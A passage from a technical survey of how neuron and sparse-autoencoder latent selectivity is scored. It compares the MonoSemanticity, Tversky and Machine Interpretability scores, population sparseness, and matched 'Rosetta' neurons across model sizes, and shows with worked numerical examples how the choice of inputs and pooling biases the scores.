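Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.6 if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. Unit A's 19 active images form 171 pairs, 45 of which contain only target images, so its score is 45 × 0.6/171, or 0.16. Unit B scores only about 0.07, barely above the average of 0.06 for all pairs in the set, even though nearly all its top images show the target. Its background response gives every image some weight, and the 900 images from other classes outweigh the 100 from the target class.

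This matters for the main finding of Pach and colleagues, which is about CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They used another image network, DINOv2, as the encoder. In every layer they tested, CLIP's best neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent of even the smallest autoencoders scored at least 0.57. Even when an autoencoder had only as many latents as the layer had neurons, about 90% of its latents scored higher than the neurons.

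An appendix to the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* suggests that much of this gap comes from density. CLIP's neurons had an average score of 0.0135 in every layer, with a standard deviation of no more than 0.0004. If the neurons differed at all in coherence, their scores would be unlikely to be this close. Their activations probably spread widely around a middle value, so rescaling gave most images a similar weight and the score came out at the average similarity of the whole image set. A neuron that followed one feature closely would then score almost the same as one that followed none. Comparisons between latents are safer because their activations are mostly zero.

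Very sparse latents have the opposite problem, because their scores can depend on a handful of images. The average cosine similarity among *m* equally weighted embeddings cannot fall below −1/(*m* − 1). The lowest score for any latent in the appendix is −0.14, which is possible only if about eight images or fewer carried nearly all the weight. The best latents in the widest autoencoders scored 1.00, as would a latent that responded to just two almost identical photographs.

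#### The score and human judgements

Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgments. They showed people the 16 most activating images of one unit beside those of another and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. Three people answered each of 1,000 such questions. The majority chose the unit with the higher score 82.8% of the time. This rate rose from 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

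The overall figure weights small and large differences in score equally, but large differences are rare. In the autoencoders that Pach and colleagues trained on CLIP with their usual 20 active latents per image, the average score was at most 0.23, with a standard deviation of up to 0.19, so two latents picked at random from the same autoencoder would typically differ by about 0.2 or less. For differences of that size, people agreed with the score about two thirds of the time. Participants also saw only the top images, so the study could not test whether a latent responds to something else at lower activations.

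A latent can also respond to a single concept and still score low, because the score measures how closely its images resemble each other. A latent for dogs of all breeds scores lower than one for golden retrievers because its images vary more. Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder on photographs of animals and plants and divided its latents into five ordered groups. The early groups had to capture broad features, and the later ones could add detail. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. Selecting latents by this score would therefore discard broad features in favor of narrow ones.

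Choosing a whole autoencoder by its average score can also favor one that reproduces the network's activations less accurately. When Pach and colleagues allowed 50 active latents per image, the average score was 0.07, and the autoencoder reproduced 74.9% of the variance in CLIP's activations. With one active latent, the average rose to 0.37, but the autoencoder reproduced only 31.3% of the variance.

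#### The choice of encoder

The score also depends on the encoder. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a version of CLIP as the encoder, the average score for the same neurons rose from 0.0135 to about 0.48. Filus and Pokuciński explain that some encoders bunch all their embeddings in one region, so even unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2, another network that combines images and text, and 0.07 for DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. Filus and Pokuciński scored latents from all three networks with each encoder, and the scores were always highest with CLIP, lower with BLIP2 and lowest with DINOv3.

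A simple rescaling removes part of the effect. If the average similarity over the whole image set is *s*₀, then (score − *s*₀)/(1 − *s*₀) is 0 for a unit that responds without regard to content and 1 for a unit with a perfect score. For one autoencoder on CLIP's last layer, Pach and colleagues found an average score of 0.23 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.62 with CLIP. Rescaling changes these to 0.22 and 0.27. It narrows the gap less in earlier layers, so it is still best to compare only scores from the same encoder and the same images.

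### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński propose the *Tversky Monosemanticity Score*, which does not use an encoder. It represents each image as the set of autoencoder latents that the image activates, and compares these sets. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled similarity as a balance of shared and distinctive features.

1. For each latent, calculate its average activation on the training data.
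2. Treat the latent as "on" for any test image that exceeds this average, and as "off" otherwise.
3. For the latent under study, draw up to 1,000 random pairs of images for which it is on.
4. For each pair, divide the number of latents that are on for both images by the number that are on for at least one.
5. Average the results.

If one photograph activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and branches, they share three of five latents, for an overlap of 0.6. A latent for wings would score well because the images that activate it would often overlap like this. If a latent responded to both islands and musical instruments, the images that activate it would have little else in common, so its score would be lower.

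Across latents, the rank correlation between this score and the MonoSemanticity score, computed with the same network as its encoder, was between 0.50 and 0.93 for autoencoders trained on DINOv3, between 0.62 and 0.82 for BLIP2, and between 0.22 and 0.90 for CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński attribute the weaker agreement for CLIP to its bunched embeddings. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the embeddings were equally bunched in every CLIP experiment, and the correlation was at least 0.78 whenever the autoencoder allowed 64 active latents. The low values came from autoencoders that allowed only 10, which also reproduced CLIP's activations much less accurately. Their latents may describe images too poorly to be a good basis for comparing them.

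The number of active latents also affects the score by setting a minimum overlap. Two images that activate the same latent share at least that one, so their overlap is at least 1/19 (0.05) with 10 active latents per image and at least 1/127 (0.008) with 64. This explains at least some of the higher scores that Filus and Pokuciński found for sparser autoencoders of one type.

They also tested whether the score predicts the effect of removing latents. For each of 18 autoencoders per network, they trained a simple classifier to recognise 100 classes from the latents, set the latents with the largest weights for a class to zero, and measured the loss of accuracy on that class. When four latents were removed, this loss correlated at 0.86 with the average Tversky score for CLIP, compared with 0.65 for the older MonoSemanticity score. For DINOv3 the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.88 and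 0.89, and for BLIP2 the MonoSemanticity score had the higher correlation, at 0.75 compared with 0.62. Since sparser autoencoders may both score higher and concentrate a class in fewer latents, sparsity alone could produce much of the correlation.

#### Circularity

A score for latents that is computed from other latents of the same autoencoder is partly circular. Suppose that each image activates ten latents, and that one of them responds to two unrelated things. If an image of one thing and an image of the other share no other latent, their overlap is 1/19, or 0.05. If the autoencoder has instead learned five copies of this latent, which take up five of the ten places, the overlap rises to 5/15, or 0.33, although the latent is no more coherent. Conversely, a latent that responds only to the colour red may score low, because red cars, roses and jumpers activate few other latents in common.

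Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge that the score relies on concepts that occur together, as they often do in natural photographs. To guard against misleading overlaps, they suggest checking how much the original network's embeddings vary among the images that activate a latent. In their experiments, this variance correlated with the score at between −0.45 and −0.94, so latents with high scores tended to respond to images that the original network represents as similar. But each autoencoder had learned from those same embeddings, so the check is only partly independent. Human judgements or another encoder would be needed to show that the similarity exists outside the network.

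An embedding-based score can also be circular. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, applied the MonoSemanticity score to an autoencoder for a clothing recommender. They measured the similarity of two products in the same 20-dimensional embeddings on which they had trained the autoencoder, and tuned its settings to maximise the average score. A latent responds to one direction in that space, so the products that activate it strongly are bound to be somewhat similar. Even if the embeddings were scattered evenly in all directions, products two standard deviations along any one direction would have an average cosine similarity of 0.2. With 768 dimensions, the figure would be 0.005. Scoring a few random directions the same way would show how much of a latent's score comes from this effect.

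### Predicting the response to a new image

Researchers can also test whether a unit's responses make sense by checking whether a person can predict them. In an established experiment, people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it very weakly. They then see two new images, one of each kind, and guess which activates the unit more. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the people with a program and called the resulting measure the *Machine Interpretability Score*.

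The program uses DreamSim to compare images. For each new image it calculates

Δ = (average similarity to the strongly activating examples) − (average similarity to the weakly activating examples).

The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(Δ₊ − Δ₋))),

where Δ₊ belongs to the new image that really does activate the unit strongly and Δ₋ to the other one. The score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks. The constant *α* sets how confident the program is, and Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it to human results for a small sample of units.

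They had human results for 767 units from nine image models, with about 30 people per unit. Human accuracy and the machine score had a correlation of 0.80, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. They then used the score to predict in advance how well people would do on untested units. From GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they took the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the low-scoring units. This is stronger evidence than the check on the MonoSemanticity score, because people had to predict responses instead of judging how similar images looked.

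Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models without human participants, who they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars. The average score for each model lay between 0.80 and 0.91. GoogLeNet, which already had a reputation for being easy to interpret, had the highest average. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, and the same pattern appeared as a single model improved during training.

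A high score doesn't mean a unit is monosemantic. Suppose a unit responds equally to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Half of the strongly activating examples are cats, so a new photograph of a cat resembles half of them, while a weakly activating photograph resembles none. The program therefore chooses correctly, as a person would. The MonoSemanticity score would be lower for this unit, because pairs of a cat and a car reduce the average similarity.

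The test also uses only the extremes of the response range, which suits Unit B better than Unit A. Unit B's strongest and weakest images would make the target class obvious. Nearly half of Unit A's active images come from other classes, and its weakest images are an arbitrary selection from the 981 to which it does not respond. The MonoSemanticity score ranked the two units in the opposite order. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the test's score describes a unit together with a method of explaining it, and could change if the examples were generated images instead of photographs.

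### The feature behind the score

Even a perfect label-free score does not identify which feature the unit responds to. A unit whose top images all show sharks might respond to the shark, the blue water or the shape of a fin, and the images would be equally similar to one another in each case. Pach and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a latent that seemed to respond to golden retrievers. When they raised its activation in a model that answers questions about images, the answers could mention any kind of dog. They suggest that the answering model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the autoencoder does.

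These scores also don't measure how strongly the feature drives the unit. The Treves–Rolls ratio and kurtosis stay the same if all activations become a thousand times smaller, and the MonoSemanticity score rescales activations to run from 0 to 1. The Tversky score depends only on whether each latent is on or off, and the Machine Interpretability Score uses activations only to select images. To find out whether the shark or the water matters, and by how much, a researcher has to name both and change one while keeping the other fixed.

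## Describing the selectivity of a whole layer or network

Each index described so far gives one number per unit, and a large network has millions of units. To compare layers or networks, researchers have to summarize these numbers, and most take the mean.

### Means, distributions and counts

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, describe a network by the mean of its layer means, as in their earlier training experiments. Fereidouni and colleagues' separability scores for autoencoders and their base models were also layer means. When layers differ in width, averaging the layer means can give a different result from averaging all the units. If a layer of 64 units has a mean of 0.2 and a layer of 512 units has a mean of 0.8, the average of the two layer means is 0.50, but the average of all 576 units is 0.73.

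Very different layers can have the same mean selectivity. The table describes three made-up layers of 100 units in a network that sorts images into ten classes.

| | Layer P | Layer Q | Layer R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity of the units | all at 0.5 | 50 at 1 (five for each class), 50 at 0 | 50 at 1 (all for sharks), 50 at 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
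| Share of units above 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of units above 0.6 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Classes with at least one unit above 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In layer P, every unit responds three times as strongly to its top class as to the rest. In layers Q and R, half of the units respond to a single class and the other half respond equally to all ten. A histogram of the scores would show the difference between P and the other two layers. The share of units above a cutoff also separates P from Q and R, but P has the larger share with a cutoff of 0.4 and the smaller share with a cutoff of 0.6. Only the number of classes covered by the selective units distinguishes Q from R.

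Units that never respond can also distort a layer's mean, because their class selectivity is 0. If 30% of a layer's units never respond and the others average 0.8, the layer mean is 0.56.

Bau and colleagues reported a count like the one in the last row, the number of distinct concepts that had a detector. Such a count can be much lower than the number of selective units. In the scene network that Zhou and colleagues examined, 30 units detected just three kinds of object: buildings, people and lamps.

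A simulation by Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, shows that such repetition can make a layer reconstruct its inputs less accurately. They trained 256 model cells on patches of photographs, with each cell learning independently. The cells came to respond to stripes at only four preferred angles. When Willmore and colleagues let active cells dampen each other's responses during training, the preferred angles spread out much more evenly, and the average error in reconstructing a set of test patterns fell from 0.61 to 0.44 or 0.31, depending on the settings. The cells' mean lifetime sparseness also fell slightly, so ranking the layers by mean sparseness would have put the one with the largest reconstruction error first.

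A wide layer will cover more features by chance than a narrow one. If an unselective unit has a 1% chance of passing the cutoff for a given feature, a layer of 100 such units will cover about 63% of features, and a layer of 1,000 will cover practically all of them. As before, shuffling the labels and recounting gives the chance level.

### Population sparseness

These summaries all start from the columns of the activation table, each of which contains one unit's responses to all inputs. *Population sparseness* uses the rows, each of which contains a whole layer's responses to one input, and measures how concentrated those responses are in a few units. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* calculates it by applying the normalised Treves–Rolls formula for lifetime sparseness to a row instead of a column, so a score near 1 means very few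 units respond to that input. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* averages population sparseness over inputs and lifetime sparseness over units, which gives the layer one score for each measure.

The two can come apart, as they do in these two layers of four units:

| Input | 1a | 1b | 1c | 1d | 2a | 2b | 2c | 2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
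| shark | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bus | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For every input, one unit in each layer gives 10 and the other three give 1, so both layers have a population sparseness of 0.79. In layer 1, each unit also gives 10 for one input and 1 for the others, so lifetime sparseness is also 0.79. In layer 2, each unit gives the same activation for every input, so lifetime sparseness is 0 and the layer provides no information about the input. Conversely, if all four units gave 10 for the lamp and 1 for every other input, lifetime sparseness would be 0.79 and population sparseness would be 0.

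Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, call the pattern in layer 2 pseudosparseness. They measure it by the average correlation between a population's responses to different inputs. This average is 1 for layer 2 and would be about 0 if each input activated a different random set of units. In 15 sets of recordings from macaques, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. Their model suggests that the main cause of pseudosparseness is variation in background activity between cells.

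One remedy is to divide each unit's responses by its own mean, which leaves lifetime sparseness unchanged and reduces the population sparseness of layer 2 to 0. The correction can also raise the score. Dong, Liu and Hu (2017), in *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, discuss recordings of 674 macaque cells and 806 images in which the mean population kurtosis rose from 12.5 to 17.4 after this correction. The mean lifetime kurtosis was only 3.5. The team that made the recordings inferred that each cell responds to a fairly simple feature and that there are very many such features. When Dong and colleagues simulated cells of this kind, population sparseness was usually higher than lifetime sparseness, so the explanation is possible, though other arrangements might produce the same pattern.

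Kurtosis also depends on the number of units. Its maximum is 5.1 for ten units and 995 for 1,000. Lehky and colleagues obtained an average of 2.2 from 66 cells and −0.7 from samples of ten. Kurtosis is therefore a poor way to compare the population sparseness of layers of different widths.

If a sparse autoencoder keeps exactly 20 of its 4,096 latents active for every input, the average latent is active on 0.49% of inputs. Individual latents can still range from always active to never active, so it helps to plot how often each one is active.

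In current language models, the share of units that matter for an input seems to fall as the models get larger. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger Llama and Qwen models tend to need a smaller fraction of their activations to maintain performance. This result doesn't show whether each unit responds to only one feature. To study that across model sizes, researchers need a way to identify comparable units.

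### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid and colleagues picked out neurons that have a counterpart in an independently trained model, and called them Rosetta neurons. They found these matched neurons in four steps:

1. Run two models on the same inputs, either about 10 million tokens of text or 50,000 generated images.
2. Align the activations. Two language models may split a text into different tokens, so the researchers cut it only where both have a boundary and average each neuron's activations within each piece. For image models, they resample the feature maps to the same grid.
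3. Calculate the Pearson correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match.

The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The vision models had up to 5 billion, and each comparison paired an image generator with a model that analyses images. For both kinds of model, the number of matched neurons followed

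matched neurons = *c* *x*^*α*,

where *x* is the average number of neurons in the models compared and *α* was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With ten times as many neurons, a model would therefore have three to five times as many matched ones, and their share would fall to between a third and a half of its earlier value. The fits are very close, with an *R*² of about 0.99, although each line rests on only three to six model sizes.

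Larger models often differ from smaller ones in their training too. To rule this out, Dravid and colleagues compared two training runs of each of five small Pythia models, all trained on the same number of tokens.

| Parameters | Neurons | Matched neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
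| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent here is 0.68. Before training, the same models had only 51 to 143 matches each, so most of the matches in trained models are probably not accidental. DINOv3 was the one family whose counts showed no steady trend with size, possibly because its training keeps its internal activations statistically similar to those from an earlier stage.

An earlier study had not settled the effect of model size. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared models that differed only in their random starting weights. It counted a neuron as universal if its highest correlation with any neuron in another model exceeded its highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons by at least 0.5, averaged across the other models. About 4.2% of neurons in GPT-2 small and 1.2% in GPT-2 medium met this criterion.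 Dravid and colleagues set no minimum correlation, which helps explain their higher counts.

### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank the features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature at rank *r* is proportional to *r*^−*β*, with *β* greater than 1. The isolation of a feature, *s*ᵣ, is its signal-to-interference ratio in the neuron that represents it most cleanly. Training is supposed to find the values that maximise

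Σ *r*^−*β* log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ *κN*,

where *N* is the number of neurons and *κ* is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings diminishing returns. The limit follows from an assumption that the total variance of the activations grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

At the optimum, a little more isolation has to be worth the same for every feature that has any. This makes *r*^−*β*/(1 + *s*ᵣ) constant, so

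*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^*β* − 1

up to a cutoff rank *r*₀, beyond which features get no isolation and stay mixed together. The cutoff grows as *N*^(1/*β*).

Suppose *β* is 2, the cutoff rank is 100, and two models produce matching neurons for a feature if its isolation is at least 3. The 50 most important features then qualify. If the number of neurons quadruples, the cutoff rises to about 200 and 100 features qualify, so twice as many neurons match, but they make up half as large a share of all neurons. Features that already qualified become more isolated. For example, the isolation of the 25th most important feature rises from 15 to about 63. The average isolation of the remaining features falls towards zero, because the total number of features is assumed to grow at least as fast as the number of neurons.

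The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a *β* between about 1.4 and 2. Nobody has measured *β* separately, so the growth in matched neurons does not test the model. The simulations that Dravid and colleagues ran do not test it either, because they gave the simulated neurons the isolation that the model predicts. The simulations show only that mutual best matching would detect such a pattern. A better test is whether matched neurons become more selective with size while the others do not, as predicted. Dravid and colleagues call this neuron polarization.

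### Evidence that the two groups move apart

*Vocabulary kurtosis* measures a neuron's selectivity in a language model. It is the kurtosis of the cosine similarities between the neuron's output weights and the output vector of each token in the vocabulary. It is high if the neuron raises or lowers the scores of a few tokens much more than those of the rest. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average for matched neurons rose with model size, while the average for the others stayed near zero.

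Vocabulary kurtosis describes a neuron's effect on the model's predictions, not which inputs activate it. Gurnee and colleagues used it to study neurons such as one that makes years between 1700 and 2050 more likely. Many unrelated contexts could activate such a neuron. They also found a neuron that responds almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. A neuron like this could have low vocabulary kurtosis if it passes that information to later layers instead of favouring particular tokens.

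*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) treats high vocabulary kurtosis as a sign of monosemanticity and tests this on neurons from Llama 2 and OLMo. However, earlier researchers had identified those neurons as monosemantic by the tokens the neurons promote, so the test also concerns output. Depth is another complication. Gurnee and colleagues, who compared neurons within the same layer, found that neurons with a focused effect on the vocabulary become common only in the second half of a model. Dravid and colleagues averaged over whole models, and the depth at which matched neurons were most common varied between model sizes.

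For vision models, the measure does concern what activates a neuron. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with maps of where it responded, and had it judge whether a single visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, the share of matched neurons that passed this test rose with model size, while the share of other neurons that passed fell. Separately, GPT-5.4 used a neuron's top images to predict which of ten new images would activate it strongly, and was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result shows that GPT-5.4 can recognise what a neuron responds to. It is weaker support for the model's judgements of monosemanticity because, as with the Machine Interpretability Score, a polysemantic neuron can be just as predictable.

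Dravid and colleagues used the kurtosis of each neuron's pre-activation value as a common measure for both kinds of model. In Pythia and OpenCLIP, this also rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed flat or fell for the others. The result is evidence about how neurons in language models respond to inputs, but kurtosis does not show whether the inputs that activate a neuron have anything in common.

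Matching may itself favour selective neurons. In the capacity model, two neurons that each represent a feature with isolation *s* have a correlation of *s*/(1 + *s*), which is 0.75 for an isolation of 3 and 0.17 for an isolation of 0.2. Some gap between matched and unmatched neurons is therefore expected at any model size, and Gurnee and colleagues had already found one in small models. The growth of the gap with model size still needs an explanation.

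Stricter selection could account for part of the growth. In the five small Pythia models, the matched share falls from 16.8% to 5.3%. If selectivity had the same bell-shaped distribution at every size and matching always picked the most selective neurons, the matched group's average would rise from 1.5 to 2.0 standard deviations above the overall mean, without any change in the neurons as a whole. But the unmatched group's average would also rise slightly, whereas in the vision models it fell. Selection alone does not explain the vision results, but it could explain more of the language results. Comparing the most selective 5% of neurons at every size, whether matched or not, would help settle how much of the growth is due to selection.

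It is also unclear whether the unmatched neurons are in superposition, as the capacity model assumes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, by mixing features that the layer as a whole keeps fully separate. If one neuron computes *f* + *g* and another computes *f* − *g*, both respond to two features, but the next layer can recover each feature perfectly by adding or subtracting the two outputs. Another training run might mix the same features in different proportions, and the two models' neurons would then match poorly even though neither model has more features than neurons.

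If the matched neurons and the rest do diverge in selectivity, a layer mean might not show it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found only small differences between models in the average interpretability of their units. For example, the share of neurons judged monosemantic could rise from 60% to 90% in the matched group and fall from 30% to 25% in the rest, while the matched group shrinks from 17% to 5% of all neurons. The overall share would then fall from 35% to 28%, even though the matched neurons had become much more selective.

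### The JavaScript neuron

Dravid and colleagues also found that the texts that most activated the matched neurons were increasingly code and mathematics in larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Random samples of unmatched neurons showed no consistent shift of this kind.

To test one specialised neuron, they used it to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in six programming languages. JavaScript makes up about 6% of the collection, or 16 million tokens. They scored each function by the neuron's mean activation over its tokens and took the highest-scoring functions until they had 16 million tokens. They then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on these functions and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on new JavaScript code.

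| Selection method | F1 | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Without further training, the perplexity was 6.73. Each method selected as many tokens as the JavaScript set contains, so precision and recall are about equal. Roughly 98% of what the matched neuron selected was therefore JavaScript, and it missed about 2% of the JavaScript functions. The unmatched neuron often selected PHP instead.

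The researchers chose both neurons before the test, using their responses to a different collection of text, so the high F1 doesn't come from picking the neuron that did best on the test. The comparison between the two neurons is less even, because the researchers searched the whole model for the matched neuron with the strongest responses to JavaScript but searched only that neuron's layer for an unmatched one. A better unmatched neuron may exist in another layer, and a single pair can't show how matched and unmatched neurons differ in general. The six languages also don't include TypeScript, which would have been a harder test because it shares most of its syntax with JavaScript.

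Prompting the same Pythia model to name the language of each function also gave an F1 of 0.98, so the neuron had no advantage in accuracy. The neuron was twice as fast, since it sits halfway through the model and the later layers don't have to run.

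## How the choice of inputs and pooling changes the score

A selectivity score depends on both the unit and the set of inputs used to test it. Adding TypeScript to the test collection would probably have lowered the JavaScript neuron's F1 of 0.98, even though the neuron itself would not have changed.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show that a single input set can be misleading. They ran four collections of sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons in the last layer. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct themes across the four collections.

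Two annotators both found a theme in 80% of the neurons' top sets, compared with 14% of random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the top sets for random directions in the layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space, where neighbouring sentences resemble each other, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to have something in common.

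The label a neuron gets can also depend on which labelled images are used. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied Network Dissection to one scene classifier with two datasets from the Broden collection, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. One was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Such neurons could be polysemantic, but the label from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cutoff on the other.

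### The inputs that lack the feature

Suppose a unit averages 10 for faces, 8 for bodies and 2 for objects. Its face selectivity index is 0.67 against objects and 0.11 against bodies. Against a mixture of bodies and objects, the index is 0.59 if a tenth of the comparison images show bodies and 0.33 if half of them do. Whether the unit passes the usual cutoff of one third therefore depends on the comparison images.

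*Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* tests each pair of categories separately, so a neuron counts as face-selective only if it responds more to faces than to objects and also more to faces than to bodies. The score also depends on which objects are in the comparison set. According to *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, cells that prefer faces also respond to generic features such as the dark holes in a leather belt or the roundness of an egg yolk. A comparison set with few round things or dark holes would make these cells look more selective for faces than they are. For reasons like these, *Neural Representation of Ambiguous Visual Objects in the Inferior Temporal Cortex* warns against comparing its index values directly with those from studies that used other images.

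In language models, the usual comparison is with random text, which makes the test easy to pass. EleutherAI, a research group, gave the example in 2024 of a latent that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Random passages seldom contain "stop", so they are unlikely to show that "the word stop" is too broad a description. EleutherAI therefore tried taking counterexamples from texts that activate similar latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a score based on the same idea. For a given latent, it finds the other latents that most often activate on the same texts, then measures how often a judge, given only the latent's description, prefers that latent's text to a text from one of the other latents.

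The right comparison set depends on the purpose of the score. A score against random text is adequate for finding a unit that distinguishes legal documents from other web pages, but it is not enough to show that the unit responds to contracts and not to other legal documents. Reporting a separate score for each comparison group shows which of these claims the data support.

### How common the feature is

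In the two image collections of Ramaswamy and colleagues, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. If Unit B's target were dogs, its precision at a threshold of 5 would be 0.85 on Pascal and 0.18 on ADE20k, and its IoU would fall from 0.84 to 0.18. A procedure that labels each unit with the highest-IoU concept could easily label Unit B "dog" on Pascal and something else on ADE20k.

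### Inputs per class and the bias from picking the best

The upward bias from picking the class with the highest mean grows as the number of inputs per class falls. Consider a unit with no preference, whose activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. With 50 inputs per class, the class means scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.14. The highest of 1,000 such means is about 1.52 on average. The mean of the rest stays at 1, so the class selectivity index is

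(1.52 − 1) / (1.52 + 1) ≈ 0.21.

The true value is 0. The table gives the average score by chance for other designs.

| Inputs per class | Ten classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Chance raises the score much more for sparse units. If a latent outputs 10 on a random 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and there are 1,000 classes of 50 inputs each, a class contains 0.5 active inputs on average. The class with the most typically contains four, so its mean activation is eight times the average and the latent scores 0.78.

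The most direct remedy is to choose the class on one half of the data and calculate its score on the other half. A class that ranked first by chance has no advantage in the second half, so a unit with no preference scores about 0 on average. Splitting the data makes the score noisier, but swapping the halves and averaging the two results can partly offset this. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly advise against scoring a description on the inputs that suggested it.

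A second remedy is to shuffle the labels and repeat the calculation, including the choice of the best class. *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* does this for electrodes in human patients. Its index is the *d*′ between the faces that produced the strongest and weakest average responses, so chance inflates it by raising the highest average and lowering the lowest. The researchers recalculated the index for 1,000 random shuffles and used the share of shuffled scores above the original as the p-value. Subtracting the average shuffled score from every unit's score would overcorrect the most selective units, because a class that is far ahead of the others did not come first by chance.

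The *bootstrap* measures uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the inputs of each class and recalculating the score each time. It does not remove the bias. If the best class is chosen again in every sample, chance inflates the score a second time, and the scores of the exponential unit average about 0.28 instead of 0.21. An interval built from these scores would lie entirely above the true value. It is better to choose the class using one half of the data and bootstrap the other half.

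### From a feature map to one number

Changing how a channel's feature map is reduced to one number can reverse the channel's measured preference. Suppose the map is a 13 × 13 grid. A photograph with a small face produces values of 10 at four positions and 0 elsewhere, while a photograph of an object produces 0.5 at all 169 positions. The *L2 norm* in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared values.

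| Reduction | Face | Object | Face selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.5 | −0.36 |
| Maximum | 10 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| L2 norm | 20 | 6.5 | 0.51 |

The mean favours weak responses spread over the whole image, and the maximum favours strong local ones but depends on a single position. The maximum or the norm is better for a feature that can be small.

Lado and Dobs compared all three reductions and scores for single positions in their study of four criteria for face selectivity. They examined five depths of a VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. They consistently found fewer face-selective channels with the mean than with the other two reductions.

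Reducing the grid also changed which criterion the most units met, from the face selectivity index at single positions to *d*′ for whole channels. This is probably because a single position gives zero for most images, so a few responses to faces can produce a high ratio of means but only a small *d*′. Combining many positions leaves fewer zeros and reduces the spread relative to the mean. Only the face selectivity index showed a clear rise in selectivity towards the deeper layers.

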